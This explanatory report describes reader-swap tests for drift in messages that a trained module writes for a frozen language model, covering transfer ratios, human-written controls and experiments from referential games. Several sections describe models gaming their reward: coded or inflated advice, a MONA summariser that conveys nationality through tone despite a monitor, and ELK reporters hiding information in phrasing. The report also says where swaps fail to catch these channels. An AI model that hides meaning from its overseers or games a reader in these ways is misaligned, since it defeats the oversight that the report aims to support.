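# Swapping the reader to detect drift in a trained module's outputs

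## The trained module, its frozen reader and what can drift

A reader swap tests text that one AI model has learned to write for another. Suppose training has made a small language model very good at writing advice that raises a large model's scores. The advice may be good, or its wording may trigger the right behaviour in that large model but help no other reader. To find out which, a tester gives the same advice to a different reader, either another model or a person, and measures how much it still helps.

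The arrangement is common because companies sell access to their strongest language models without releasing the weights, the numerical parameters that training adjusts. A customer cannot retrain such a model but can change the text that goes into it. In *How to Train Your Advisor*, Asawa, Zhu and colleagues (2026) therefore train a small open model to write advice for each task and insert that advice into the large model's prompt. *AdviSD* (2026) and *Hindsight Structured Advice Distillation* (2026) also present advisers for frozen models, whose weights stay fixed. In *RLPE*, Singhal, Maamari and Tambwekar (2026) train an adviser with nine billion parameters to write a single prompt, which the large model then uses for every question in a benchmark. In this report, the module is the component being trained, messages are its outputs, and the original reader is the frozen model whose success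 supplies the reward.

### One training step

In one simple task from Asawa and colleagues, five users want reviews of books and films. Each user has a preferred length between 10 and 1,000 words, which no prompt mentions. The module is Qwen2.5 7B Instruct, a small open model, and the original reader is OpenAI's GPT-4o mini.

1. The module receives a request, for example a review of *Frankenstein* for a user called Matei, and writes a few sentences of advice.
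2. The reader receives the request together with the advice and writes the review.
3. A program counts the words and computes the reward, 1 / (1 + |L − P| / P), where L is the length of the review and P is the length the user prefers.
4. The training algorithm changes the module's weights so that advice which led to a high reward becomes more probable. The reader's weights stay as they were.

The algorithm, Group Relative Policy Optimization, samples several pieces of advice for the same request and reinforces those that score above the group's average. It uses only the reader's output, so the reader can be a model that the trainer can access only through a paid API.

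Matei prefers ten-word reviews. Before training, the module recommended 500 to 600 words, and a 550-word review from the reader would have earned a reward of about 0.02. Training on the scores alone brought the recommendation down to 8 to 10 words, and a nine-word review earns 0.91.

In this case the trained advice is plain English, and it is true. The reward did not make it so. Write x for the request, m for the message, y for the reader's output and R for the score. Training then maximises

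E[ R(x, y) ], with m drawn from module(· | x) and y drawn from reader(· | x, m).

The message enters this expression only as an input to the frozen reader. Two messages that give the reader the same distribution of outputs earn the same expected reward, even if one is a clear instruction and the other is nonsense. If a false message produces better outputs than a true one, training favours the false one.

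Suppose, hypothetically, that GPT-4o mini writes 700 words when the advice calls for 1,000, and 1,000 when the advice calls for 1,400. For a user who wants 1,000 words, the accurate advice scores 0.77 and the inflated advice scores 1, so the module drifts towards inflated numbers. With a reader that counts properly, the inflated advice would produce 1,400 words and score 0.71. This drift isn't sinister, since an editor does much the same with a contributor who always files short, but the number in the message is no longer the number the user wants. Asawa and colleagues call their trained advice "especially tailored" to GPT-4o mini to explain somewhat weaker results with GPT-5 on two of their tasks.

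Sullivan and Koller (2026), in *On Language Drift during RLVR Post-Training*, prove a related result about chains of thought, the reasoning text that a model writes before its answer. They define drift as the expected Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how far one probability distribution lies from another, between human language and the model's. They show that this divergence has no upper limit when training rewards only the final answer, but has a finite one when training consists of imitating a fixed set of examples. The theorem is weaker than it sounds, because the divergence goes to infinity as soon as the model's probability for any text that people write goes to zero, so a terse but readable writer could count as having drifted without bound. They also state that outcome-only reward permits drift but does not by itself cause it. Their setting also differs from the adviser's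 because the same model writes and uses the reasoning, so writer and reader change together.

### What freezing the reader prevents

When a module and its reader are both trained, they can develop their own language. Lee, Cho and Kiela (2019), in *Countering Language Drift via Visual Grounding*, chained a French-to-English translation model to an English-to-German one and trained both on the quality of the German. The German's BLEU score, which measures overlap with a reference translation on a scale of 0 to 100, rose from 16.3 to 24.5, while the score for the intermediate English fell from 27.2 to 12.4. One of the trained models wrote "punk" in 15 of the 35 cases where the reference had "child", though no training text used the word that way. The second model had learned to translate "punk" as *Kind*, the German for "child", so the German was still correct.

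Little of the improvement in the German depended on the English getting worse. When Lee and colleagues held the first model fixed and trained only the second, the German still scored 22.4, roughly two points less than with the drift.

A convention like "punk" develops as the writer and reader adjust to each other. The writer departs slightly from normal usage, the reader learns what the unusual word goes with, and the word then earns a higher reward than before. Freezing the reader stops this cycle, so "punk" can earn a reward only if the reader already translated it as *Kind* before the module wrote anything.

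Lewis, Yarats and colleagues (2017), in *Deal or No Deal?*, trained an agent to bargain in English over books, hats and balls. Updating both bargainers "led to divergence from human language", so they froze the partner, a model that imitated human negotiators. As a further precaution, they mixed ordinary imitation updates into the agent's training. The language stayed mostly fluent, but the agent still learned its partner's weaknesses. Its average score against the frozen partner rose from 5.4 to 7.1 out of 10, counting failed negotiations as zero. Against people, it scored 4.3, below the 4.7 of the version that had only imitated humans.

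The agents' tactics explain the difference. Agents that optimised for the score tended to rephrase the same demand turn after turn. This worked better on the frozen partner than on people, who often preferred to walk away with nothing. A stronger version, which also simulated the rest of the conversation before choosing each message, would sometimes open with "Deal" and then make a counter-offer. Lewis and colleagues suggest this worked because, in the human dialogues, messages that begin with agreement usually come at the end, and partners rarely reply to them with more bargaining. The frozen partner had learned this pattern from those dialogues, and opening with "Deal" exploited it. Bargaining is an imperfect parallel to advising, because the agent was trying to beat its partner, whereas an adviser tries to help its reader succeed. A person who refuses a hard bargain may also have understood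 it fully. Still, the example shows how a module can benefit from a fixed habit in a frozen reader without changing the reader at all.

A frozen reader also keeps the same quirks throughout training, which gives the module many chances to find them. A single run of the kind Singhal and colleagues describe generates 12,800 candidate prompts for one reader. The result may be interface gaming, where the module raises its reward by exploiting quirks of the original reader instead of conveying content that other readers could use.

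### Structural, semantic and pragmatic drift

Drift in a module's messages is movement during training away from what they would mean to an ordinary competent reader. *Multi-agent Communication meets Natural Language* (Lazaridou, Potapenko and Tieleman, 2020) divides drift into three kinds, with examples from a game in which a speaker describes one of two cartoon scenes and a listener picks the right one.

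Structural drift is the loss of fluency and grammar. For example, one speaker produced "it is camping camping" and continued in the same way. This drift is easy to detect because an ordinary language model gives such text a very low probability.

In semantic drift, sentences stay grammatical but their words stop matching what they describe. For example, a speaker wrote "tree" where the picture showed the ground. A fluency check misses this error because catching it requires comparing the message with its subject. Lazaridou and colleagues did this with a second model that scores a caption against the picture. The inflated word count in the invented case above would also be semantic drift.

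Pragmatic drift is harder to see. The message is fluent and accurate, but the original reader interprets it differently from people. In one round, the speaker offered "Mike has a hat", which was true of both pictures. A person could only guess, but the listener that had trained with the speaker chose correctly. Lazaridou and colleagues suggest that the pair may have come to treat the sentence as meaning a yellow hat, or even something about the brightness of the pixels. The speaker in that experiment could only choose among captions that people had written for the target picture, so a checker would have found no mistake in the message itself.

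*Towards More Human-like AI Communication* (Brandizzi, 2023), a review of the field, attributes pragmatic drift to speaker and listener adapting to each other. Freezing the reader stops it from adapting, but the module can still adapt to how that reader already interprets words. Suppose the advice for Matei were only that he likes his reviews brief, which is true and in good English. If GPT-4o mini happened to answer "brief" with ten words, the reward would be near its maximum and training would do little to make the module add the number, though another model might write a paragraph and a person half a page. Consistent with this, Lazaridou and colleagues found that speakers trained against a fixed listener still did better with that listener than with people.

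### Swapping the reader

Success with one partner is poor evidence of shared meaning. *Successful Misunderstandings* (Kondylidis, Yaman and colleagues, 2025) tests this with a game. A sender sees the state of the world and sends a signal, a receiver in a separate environment picks an action, and both learn only whether they earned the reward. Pairs of agents always reached the best possible score. In some pairs, though, the sender would have chosen a different action if it had received its own signal, so the two agents interpreted the signal differently, and their rewards did not reveal this. Adding a third agent exposed the mismatch, because the agents with different interpretations could not coordinate successfully with it.

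The reader swap applies the same idea to a trained module. The tester gives the module's messages, unchanged, to a held-out reader and scores the result on the same task. A held-out reader is a model or person that played no part in training the module or in choosing among its versions. The main measure is the transfer ratio, which is the held-out reader's improvement divided by the original reader's.

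Requiring the module's outputs to stay unchanged when the reader is swapped rules out many similar experiments. When Singhal and colleagues tried their adviser on new models, it first studied each model's mistakes and then wrote new prompts for it. Their experiment tests whether the module's skill carries over, but a module could pass by learning each reader's quirks in turn. Asawa and colleagues' adviser for writing reviews sees only the request, so its advice stays the same when the reader changes. Their adviser for tax calculations first reads the reader's own attempt, so its advice changes with the reader.

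The mildest swap replaces the original reader with another model from the same family, for example GPT-4o mini with GPT-5. The two may well share quirks, so a message that exploits them could still pass. A stronger swap uses a model from another family, such as Anthropic's Claude, which is less likely to share those quirks. The most demanding swap uses a person. It is also the most direct test, since drift is a departure from what messages mean to ordinary readers.

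Sullivan and Koller used models as outside readers in this way. They trained three small models on school mathematics problems, using reward in some runs and imitation in others, and then asked three other models to guess each final answer from part of the reasoning, without seeing the question. Llama's and Gemma's reasoning was harder to follow after reward training than after imitation training. Qwen's showed almost no difference, probably because it could already solve many of the problems and mainly had to learn to stop after answering. Copies of Llama or Gemma from separate reward-training runs also had more trouble following one another than copies trained by imitation did, which suggests that each run had drifted in its own direction. The models had only 1 to 1.5 billion parameters and were trained on one dataset, so the size of the effect may not carry over to larger models. Still,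 the finding is evidence against relying on a copy of the module from another training run to interpret its outputs.

This matters most to whoever supervises such a system. *Verifiable Semantics for Agent-to-Agent Communication* (2026) notes that groups of agents under task reward often develop private protocols that are efficient but opaque, and *Where Should Language Sit in a Multimodal Model?* (2026) lists readability by bystanders as one benefit of a shared language. An overseer who reads an adviser's messages to learn what it has been telling the large model is such a bystander, and also a held-out reader. If people can use the messages about as well as the original reader can, her reading captures much of what makes them work. If people get nothing from them, the large model may be responding to something she does not see. Garbled text would at least warn her of this, but pragmatic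 drift would not, because each message in the log would be a sensible English sentence.

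## The argument from lost usefulness to a private code

A reader swap produces four average scores, because each of two readers works with the module's messages from before training and from after it. From here on, m stands for a module and R for a reader. U(m, R) is the mean score of reader R given messages from module m, where m0 is the untrained module and m1 the trained one. A reader's gain is

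G(R) = U(m1, R) − U(m0, R).

Three other measures build on it:

- reader-specific gain = G(original) − G(held-out)
- transfer ratio = G(held-out) / G(original)
- share of headroom gained = G(R) / (best attainable score − U(m0, R))

Each reader needs its own gain because a text's usefulness depends on who reads it. *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints* (Xu, Zhao and colleagues, 2020) gives the example of encrypted messages intercepted from an opponent. Classical information theory counts these as highly informative about the opponent's plans, since unlimited computing power could decrypt them, but an analyst who cannot decrypt them learns almost nothing. The paper therefore defines information relative to the prediction methods available to the observer.

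Anwar, Piskorz and colleagues (2026), in *A Decision-Theoretic Formalisation of Steganography With Applications to LLM Monitoring*, apply this idea to hidden content in the writing of language models. They take the improvement of the reader who may know the code, subtract the other reader's improvement, and divide the difference by the first reader's improvement. The result equals 1 minus the transfer ratio, except that their baseline is no message, whereas the baseline for G is the untrained module's messages.

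The choice of baseline can change whether a module appears to have drifted. Suppose two readers each score 45 without advice and 60 with the untrained module's advice. After training, the original reader scores 80 and the held-out reader still scores 60. With no advice as the baseline, the transfer ratio is 15/35, or 0.43, so the advice seems to keep almost half its value for the held-out reader. With the untrained module as the baseline, the ratio is zero, because the advice helped the held-out reader just as much before training. Drift happens during training, so a test for it needs the untrained module as its baseline.

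### Why final scores mislead

In the invented example below, scores run from 0 to 100 and all four readers receive the same advice.

| Reader | Score with m0 | Score with m1 | Gain | Transfer ratio | Share of headroom |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 60 | 80 | 20 | – | 0.50 |
| A, weaker | 30 | 50 | 20 | 1.00 | 0.29 |
| B, stronger | 90 | 95 | 5 | 0.25 | 0.50 |
| C, stronger | 90 | 90 | 0 | 0.00 | 0.00 |

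Reader A gained as much from the advice as the original reader did, and C gained nothing. A tester who looked only at final scores would miss this and conclude that the advice fails with A and works very well with B and C.

The transfer ratio corrects both mistakes but is unfair to B, which had only ten points left to gain and gained half of them, the same share as the original reader. Dividing by headroom is fairer to B but makes A look bad, even though A's 20-point gain is just as real and A may be unable to answer many of the remaining questions with any advice. Neither correction suits every reader, so a tester should publish the four underlying scores along with any ratio.

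Transfer ratios can also exceed 1. Anwar and colleagues had a Qwen model with 14 billion parameters write out its reasoning on maths and other problems, then gave that reasoning to a Qwen model with 3 billion. The small model had started from a lower score, so it gained more from the reasoning than the large one did, as long as the text stayed mostly legible.

### The inference and its hidden premise

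Suppose the transfer ratio is low. The argument from there to a private code goes as follows.

1. Training raised the original reader's score, on questions that were not part of the training.
2. A competent held-out reader gained much less from the same messages.
3. A competent reader gains about as much as the original reader from what a message ordinarily means.
4. So a large part of the original reader's gain came from something else, and the best explanation is a private code, in which messages tell the original reader something that their ordinary meaning does not.

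Measurement can settle the first premise and most of the second. The third premise usually goes unstated. It is the weak one because readers differ in many ways that have nothing to do with codes.

Even if all three premises hold, they support only interface gaming, and calling the result a private code slightly overstates it, since a private code is one form of interface gaming. The inflated word counts in the earlier invented case are a code of a sort, because "1,400 words" means 1,000 to the original reader. But a module might also find a phrase that makes one particular model check its arithmetic. That phrase would lower the transfer ratio just as a code would, though it carries no information about the task. Anwar and colleagues acknowledge a similar limit in their own measure, which cannot distinguish information that a writer has hidden from information that the second reader is too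 weak to use.

### Four rival explanations

The most useful control against the rival explanations is advice written by a person, with the same content and layout as the module's, and given to both readers. Suppose the original reader scores 60 with the untrained module's advice, 75 with the human-written advice and 80 with the trained module's. The held-out reader scores 50, 64 and 54. Compared with the untrained module's advice, the human-written advice raises the held-out reader's score by 14 points, close to the original reader's 15, but the trained module's advice raises it by only 4, compared with 20 for the original reader. The held-out reader can evidently use plain advice on this task, so the loss comes from the module's messages. If the human-written advice had raised its score only to 53, that advice would have transferred as badly as the module's, and the low transfer ratio would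 be a false alarm.

The control needs human-written messages that help the original reader, since otherwise there is no gain to compare. It also needs a person who knows what the messages should contain, which is a serious limit if the module has found something people do not know.

**The new reader is less able.** Anwar and colleagues prove with a very small example that this alone can produce a gap. The reader has to guess a number that is equally likely to be 0 or 1, and the message is that number plus random noise. A reader that guesses 1 whenever the message exceeds one half is right about 69% of the time. A reader so limited that it always guesses 1 is right 50% of the time. The message improves the first reader's accuracy by about 19 percentage points and doesn't improve the second's at all, even though nothing is hidden in it.

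*MONA* (2025) reports a similar result with real models. A language model summarises an invented loan application and then decides, from its own summary alone, whether to accept it. The experimenters had a frozen Gemini 1.5 Flash make the decision from the summaries instead and measured how far the reward fell. One training method gave the summarising step no credit for the later decision, and its summaries stayed neutral. The swap still reduced the reward by about half, because the trained model had learned which decisions the task rewarded and Gemini had not. Under ordinary reinforcement learning the summaries came to carry covert information, and by the end of training the swap reduced the reward by about as much. A tester could not have distinguished the neutral summaries from those carrying covert information by the size of the loss alone.

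An adviser's original reader is frozen, so training cannot make it better at the task than the held-out reader, as happened with the decider. But it may have been better from the start. Besides the human-written messages, Anwar and colleagues recommend trying several readers of different ability. If the gap persists with very capable readers, the held-out reader's weakness is a poor explanation for it.

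But a tester who keeps choosing stronger readers to avoid false alarms will miss more drift, because a capable reader can work out a private code. In one experiment by Anwar and colleagues, the messages did contain a code, and the gap shrank as the second reader got more room to reason, because it worked the code out. Using a reader related to the model that wrote the text can have the same effect. Readers built on GPT-4.1 recovered more from the coded text of another GPT-4.1 model than readers built on the newer GPT-5 did, perhaps because related models share tendencies or because the newer models have stricter guardrails.

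**The new reader already has the knowledge in the advice.** Advice to use the current year's tax table helps a model that tends to use an old one, but not a model that always checks the year. Human-written advice would also produce little gain in this case, as it would with a weak reader. The held-out reader's baseline distinguishes the two explanations because it is low if the reader lacks the ability and high if the reader already has the knowledge.

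A tester can also restrict the comparison to questions that both readers get wrong with the untrained module's advice. The tester should select these questions in a separate run, because some of the failures happen by chance and would disappear on a second attempt with any advice. A task that depends on information no reader could know in advance is better still. The review-writing task of Asawa and colleagues is an example, because no model can guess that Matei likes his reviews ten words long.

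**The message is honestly tailored to the original reader.** Clark and Murphy (1982), in *Audience design in meaning and reference*, observe that speakers fit what they say to the knowledge they share with their listeners, and that listeners often find the right interpretation only by assuming that the speaker did so. Someone who mentions Aloysius by name to a mutual friend is not speaking in code, even if a stranger nearby has no idea who he is. Wilkes-Gibbs and Clark (1992) cite experiments that compare partners with overhearers in general, and others on partners who were trying to conceal what they meant. An overhearer's confusion alone does not show whether the partners are concealing anything.

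An adviser may likewise learn that its reader drops minus signs and keep reminding it about them. The reminder is true and any reader would understand it, but it doesn't help a model that handles signs correctly. As a control, the tester should ask someone to study the original reader's mistakes and write advice for that reader, because ordinary human-written advice is not tailored. If the tailored advice loses as much usefulness in the swap as the module's advice does, tailoring is enough to explain the loss.

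Comparing the instructions in the message with what the original reader does also helps. A module that selects its content to suit the reader has not drifted, since its words still mean what they usually mean. The inflated word counts are a case of drift because their meaning has changed. Some cases will fall in between, such as the advice that Matei likes brief reviews.

**The prompt format does not suit the new reader.** Models can be sensitive to layout and style. In another loan experiment, Anwar and colleagues trained a second reader on short, bulleted summaries and then gave it long, hedged ones that contained a real code. It output "accept" almost regardless of the applicant's finances and was right 47.8% of the time, while the reader that could use the code was always right. When the second reader first rewrote each summary in its own style, its accuracy rose to 65.2%, close to its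 68.2% on ordinary summaries. The mismatch in style had inflated the gap between the two readers from about 35 points to 52.

Human-written messages in the module's exact layout will expose this problem, and letting the new reader restate the message before answering may fix it. But with another set of summaries in the same study, restating left the gap at about 50 points. Those summaries contained invented risk factors that misled the second reader, while the reader that had learned the code had also learned to ignore them.

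### Why full transfer does not prove honesty

A transfer ratio near 1 would show that the messages are honest only if the two readers had no quirks in common. If the held-out reader also wrote too little, the inflated word counts would help both readers equally, and the transfer ratio would be 1 even though the numbers were false.

Language models share many of their mistakes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) compares 2,485 pairs of models on questions from HELM, a large collection of benchmarks. When both models in a pair were wrong, they gave the same wrong answer about 60% of the time. On a question with four options, wrong answers picked at random would match a third of the time. Models from the same company matched only two percentage points more often, and more accurate models also matched more often.

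*When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* (2026) found signs of the same pattern between GPT-4.1 and Claude models on difficult science questions. All four models missed six of the 46 questions, and models from different companies tended to be confident in the wrong answers they shared. The sample is small, and one comparison rests on only 12 questions. Sharing a wrong answer is also not quite the same as reacting alike to an odd phrase. Still, these results are a reason to expect less from switching to a reader from another model family.

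*MONA* gives an example in which the harm came from a frozen reader's quirk. In its invented data, the rewarded decision was always to accept Welsh applicants and reject English ones, while income and expenses predicted that decision only 70% of the time. A separate monitor penalised any mention of nationality in the summary. In one experiment, the summariser's reward came from a frozen model's decisions, exactly as in the adviser's case. The summariser soon learned to convey nationality through tone, and the frozen model's decisions followed the tone. A pair of summaries from the ordinary training runs illustrates this kind of difference in tone. An applicant who earns $61,468 and spends $61,113 has "a very low debt-to-income ratio" if she is Welsh, but "very little disposable income" if she is English.

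Swapping the reader would probably not have caught this. Anwar and colleagues trained a similar summariser and gave its summaries to both the trained model and the untrained version of the same model. Both made the rewarded decision about 88% of the time, far above the 70% that the finances allow, and the untrained version gained more from the summaries than the trained one. The summaries were just as useful to the new reader, yet they still conveyed a prejudice that they never stated. Anwar and colleagues conclude that any capable model could use the tone. That is plausible, though their second reader was only an untrained version of the first.

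Swapping the reader did detect a private convention in the ordinary training runs in *MONA*, where the summariser and the decider learned together. Early in training, replacing the decider with the frozen Gemini lowered performance only slightly, which suggests that the summaries were exploiting a reaction to tone that Gemini shared. Later the summariser and the decider developed their own convention, and the swap lowered performance more. With a frozen reader, only the early stage can occur. Swapping in another model then catches messages that exploit habits peculiar to the original reader, but misses those that exploit habits the models share. Some prompts that people cannot read also work on several models, so transfer between models does not guarantee that a message is intelligible to people.

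A swap also measures performance only on the task the tester chose. Anwar and colleagues prove that, for any finite list of tasks, a message can contain hidden information that helps with none of them but helps with some other task. The reward described so far gives an adviser no reason to include such information. This limitation matters more if the module has been trained for several purposes and the tester checks only one.

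### The 2022 prize for eliciting latent knowledge

The idea of judging a model's answers by their usefulness to another model came up in a 2022 contest on a problem from *Eliciting latent knowledge*, a report by the Alignment Research Center, an AI safety research organisation. In the problem, a model called the predictor forecasts what a security camera will show. If a thief takes a diamond and puts a screen playing old footage in front of the camera, the picture stays the same. The predictor may represent the theft internally, but its forecast still shows a diamond on a pedestal. The task is to train another model, the reporter, to read the predictor's internal state and answer questions such as whether the diamond is still there.

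People can supply correct answers only for cases they can judge themselves. Those answers would all be matched both by a direct translator, which reports the information in the predictor, and by a human simulator, which reports what a person watching the video would believe. After the theft, the human simulator reports that the diamond is safe.

To win a prize, an entry had to survive every counterexample published by then. The Alignment Research Center's *Prizes for ELK proposals* asked for solutions that hold in the worst case, but acknowledged that such cases might never arise in practice. The counterexamples therefore show what could go wrong, but not how often it would. According to the center's *ELK prize results*, 32 of the 197 proposals submitted won prizes.

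The largest group of winners, 18 people, proposed versions of one strategy. A second AI uses the reporter's answers to do a task, and the reporter earns a reward if the answers help. In the most common version, the second AI guesses the predictor's activations, the internal numbers it computes while making a forecast. In other versions, it predicts future observations or defends the sensors. The winners hoped that a direct translator would be more useful than a human simulator, because its answers include things the video does not show. Unlike an adviser's original reader, the second AI is also in training, so the pair can develop conventions like "punk" for "child".

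The organisers' first counterexample was information carried in the phrasing. A reporter can word the same answer in many ways, and its choice of wording can convey a great deal to a partner that has learned the convention, even if every answer is true. A held-out reader that has not learned the convention gains only from what the answers mean, so the transfer ratio falls and the reader-specific gain roughly measures the extra channel. The swap would show that such a channel exists, but not whether any particular answer is wrong. It could also miss phrasing that all models respond to, such as the tone of a loan summary.

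To remedy this, entrants proposed removing variation in wording, or asking only questions with a few possible answers, and requiring the answers to be consistent with one another. Proposals without such a remedy received at most an honourable mention.

The harder counterexample concerns answers that a human cannot check. Many possible states of the world fit what a person can see, so a reporter can choose among them to pass information to its partner instead of describing the world. The organisers' extreme example is a question about the dark side of the moon. Excluding irrelevant questions would deal with that case, but where someone may have tampered with the sensors, a human is just as unable to check relevant facts, including whether any tampering took place.

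A swap would also register this. A held-out reader would take the answers as reports about the world and do worse at guessing the activations, so the transfer ratio would be low. But the ratio could also be low because the answers are true and concern matters too unfamiliar for the new reader to use. The tester would normally use the human-written messages to tell these explanations apart, but nobody can write them here because nobody knows the right answers. The tester would learn that the two readers get different things from the answers, but not whether the answers are true.

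Changing to a human reader does not solve this. Some entrants suggested rewarding answers that help a person predict the rest of the video, and the Alignment Research Center replied that the human simulator would do better on that test than the direct translator. If the diamond is gone and the screen is up, a person told that the diamond is safe will correctly expect the camera to go on showing it, while a person told only that it is gone will expect an empty pedestal and get the video wrong. Requiring several separately trained reporters to agree does not solve it either, because if training favours human simulators, they will all agree that the diamond is safe.

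## Experiments with speakers and listeners

Much of the evidence on reader swaps comes from referential games, in which a speaker describes a target image and a listener has to pick it out from other images, called distractors. When the speaker is a model trained on rewards from a frozen listener model, the speaker is the module and the listener is its original reader.

The game suits the question because people can play it without preparation and every choice is clearly right or wrong. Guessing gives an expected score of one half with two images and one third with three. A model can stand in for people only if it fails with the same speakers they do, so a tester can check model readers against people's scores. Many image collections also come with captions written by people, which can serve as control messages.

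### Three listeners for each speaker

Lazaridou and colleagues tested each of their speakers with three kinds of listener in a cartoon game, whose difficult version had 1,000 pairs of similar scenes. The joint listener learned together with the speaker. The fixed listener learned beforehand from human captions that shared few words with the distractor's captions, and then stayed frozen. The third kind was people, who made 400 choices of image for each speaker. They worked in three sessions that mixed messages from several speakers, so that nobody could get used to one speaker's habits.

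The speakers differed in how the reward could change their language. The captioner imitated human captions and received no reward from the game. The speaker trained from scratch learned only from that reward and began with 100 meaningless symbols. Reward finetuning started from the captioner and changed its weights, with or without a KL penalty, which penalizes departures from the captioner's probabilities. Multi-task training combined training on captions with training on the game. The noisy-channel speaker left the captioner unchanged, drew 20 captions from it and learned to choose among them by predicting which image the listener would pick.

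| Speaker (difficult pairs) | Joint listener | Fixed listener | People |
|---|---|---|---|
| Captioner, best of 20 samples | 0.78 | 0.77 | 0.77 |
| Trained from scratch | 0.98 | – | 0.50 |
| Reward finetuning, no KL penalty | 0.82 | 0.63 | 0.62 |
| Reward finetuning, KL penalty | 0.79 | 0.77 | 0.69 |
| Multi-task | 0.94 | 0.71 | 0.71 |
| Noisy channel | 0.83 | 0.84 | 0.86 |
| Human caption, random | 0.74 | 0.72 | 0.81 |
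| Human caption, most distinctive | 0.73 | 0.82 | 0.87 |

The speaker trained from scratch scored highest with its partner, but people interpreting its output did no better than chance. Finetuning without the penalty also damaged the language. In that case the fixed listener was a good substitute for people, scoring 0.63 to their 0.62. Across all the speakers, the fixed listener's scores predicted human success, while the joint listener's did not.

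Swapping the reader failed in the case where a tester would most need it. With the KL penalty, the finetuned speaker scored 0.77 with the fixed listener, the same as the captioner, so swapping to that listener would not have revealed a problem. People scored 0.69 with the finetuned speaker, eight points lower than with the captioner. With 400 choices per speaker, chance could explain a difference of about six points, so the loss is probably real, though its size is uncertain. The penalty had kept the sentences fluent, but they could still be wrong. In one example, the speaker incorrectly put Mike on top of the tent.

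People also understand real captions better than the fixed listener does, by nine points on captions picked at random and five on the most distinctive ones. The multi-task speaker's equal scores of 0.71 therefore suggest some drift, because people would probably have been several points ahead if its messages had been ordinary English. A raw gap between a model reader and people can thus understate drift, which is another reason to compare gains.

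### Training against the frozen listener

The joint listener could develop conventions with its speaker, as the translation models did with "punk". Lazaridou and colleagues therefore retrained four speakers using rewards from the fixed listener alone, which is the adviser's situation. The captioner scored 0.77 with both kinds of listener, and the gains below are measured from that score.

| Speaker | Fixed listener | People | Gain, fixed | Gain, people |
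|---|---|---|---|---|
| Multi-task | 0.80 | 0.68 | +0.03 | −0.09 |
| Reward finetuning, KL penalty | 0.81 | 0.75 | +0.04 | −0.02 |
| Product of experts | 0.93 | 0.86 | +0.16 | +0.09 |
| Noisy channel | 0.88 | 0.87 | +0.11 | +0.10 |

The multi-task speaker improved with its frozen listener but got worse with people. The product-of-experts speaker, which also chooses among the captioner's samples but has no model of the listener, earned the highest reward of the four speakers. It beat the noisy-channel speaker by five points with the frozen listener but did no better than it with people.

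Of the four speakers, only the two that had to choose among the captioner's sentences helped people. The sample is small, but one would expect this pattern if drift comes from the freedom to alter the language itself.

The choice of baseline matters here too. With the captioner's sampled captions as the baseline, the scores above give a ratio of 0.91 for the noisy-channel speaker and 0.56 for the product of experts. If the captioner instead writes greedily, taking the most probable word at each step, it scores 0.73 with the fixed listener and 0.78 with people, and the ratios fall to 0.60 and 0.40. The order stays the same, but if the pass mark were 0.8, the noisy-channel speaker would pass with the sampling baseline and fail with the greedy one. Sampling is the fairer baseline here because both speakers choose among samples.

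### Drift in accurate English

In the experiment that produced "Mike has a hat", the speaker could only choose among human captions, so bad English could not be the explanation. Lazaridou and colleagues ran three versions of the experiment, each letting training change more of the two models than the one before.

When training did not change either model's vision network, the joint listener scored 0.88 and people scored 0.92, a difference of −0.04. When training also changed the speaker's vision network, the scores were 0.92 and 0.90. When it changed both vision networks, they were 0.96 and 0.88, a difference of +0.08.

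Eight of the twelve points came from the joint listener's improvement and four from people's decline. People still did better with these captions than with captions picked at random, so the messages were still of some use. But the speaker increasingly chose captions for reasons that people could not share. The widest gap required changes to the listener's vision, which cannot happen with a frozen reader.

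Drift can be measured without a second reader if the language is artificial and has a dictionary. *Countering Language Drift with Seeded Iterated Learning* (Lu, Singhal and colleagues, 2020) used a Lewis signalling game, in which a sender named an object's properties and a receiver reconstructed the object. Each object had five properties, each with five possible values, and the language had one word for each of the 25 values. After some practice with the dictionary, the sender used the right word about 65% of the time and the receiver recovered about 65% of the properties.

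Training both models on the reward led the sender to name more properties correctly and the receiver to recover more. But the receiver ended up recovering more properties than the sender named correctly, so it was getting some right from the wrong words. Tracking only the sender's vocabulary would have shown an improvement, because the reward corrected many ordinary mistakes while also allowing new ones that the receiver had learned to interpret.

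Lu and colleagues found the same divergence in the French–English–German translation game. The German gained 11.3 BLEU points while the English lost 10.2. They then had a copy of the sender train on the reward for a while, and had the original imitate the copy's messages for a limited number of steps. The limit favours regular usage because it is easier to learn than odd conventions. With this remedy, the German gained 12.6 points and the English stayed as good as before, so the drift was not necessary for the task. When Lu and colleagues stopped the remedy partway through training, the English soon began to deteriorate.

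### Overconfident listeners

Freezing the listener does not prevent a complete breakdown. Wang, White and colleagues (2021) trained speakers against frozen listeners in *Calibrate your listeners! Robust communication-based training for pragmatic speakers*, using pictures of coloured shapes with two distractors for each target. One speaker could use only the 15 tokens (words or parts of words) that occur in descriptions of the shapes. Another could use the roughly 51,000 tokens of GPT-2, an early large language model.

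On new games, the speaker with the small vocabulary succeeded 90% of the time with its training listener and 80% with held-out listeners. The speaker with the large vocabulary succeeded 94% of the time with its training listener but only 36% with held-out listeners, close to the 33% expected from guessing. The transfer ratio, which divides the improvement over guessing with held-out listeners by the improvement with the training listener, was 0.82 for the small vocabulary and about 0.04 for the large one. Only 1% of the tokens in the large-vocabulary messages belonged to the language of shapes and colours.

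The held-out listeners had the same design as the training listener but had learned from different games. Swapping listeners within one family is normally a mild test, but here it fully exposed the problem. The listeners had learned from descriptions that used a tiny part of the vocabulary, so their responses to all other tokens were probably accidents of training that differed between listeners.

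The listeners were confident even when a message was full of unfamiliar tokens, which should have made them unsure. Training rewarded the speaker when that confidence was in the target, because the speaker's loss is −log p, where p is the probability that the listener gives to the target. If an unfamiliar string makes the listener 99% sure of the right image, the loss is 0.01, as low as for a perfect description. If the listener spreads its probability evenly over three images, the loss is 1.10. Training therefore favored any string that happened to make this particular listener sure of the right answer, and with 51,000 tokens to choose from, there were many such strings.

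Wang and colleagues replaced the single listener with an ensemble and used the average of its members' probabilities. Suppose a nonsense string makes one of 30 listeners 99% sure of the target, while the other 29 give the target an average probability of one third. The ensemble's probability is about 0.36, so the string scores little better than guessing. "Red circle" makes nearly all the listeners confident, so its average stays high.

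Larger ensembles, of up to 30 listeners, closed the gap between training listeners and held-out ones. A substitute that needs less compute, repeatedly switching off random parts of one listener's network, did not help because the listener stayed just as confident about nonsense.

Even with 30 listeners, only about 48% of the speaker's tokens came from the vocabulary of the shapes. New listeners could use these messages, but Wang and colleagues did not test them on people, who might have understood them less well. The new listeners were also built and trained the same way as the 30, so the result is weak evidence about readers of a different design. An ensemble removes the reward only for quirks that its members do not share, so shared quirks are still rewarded.

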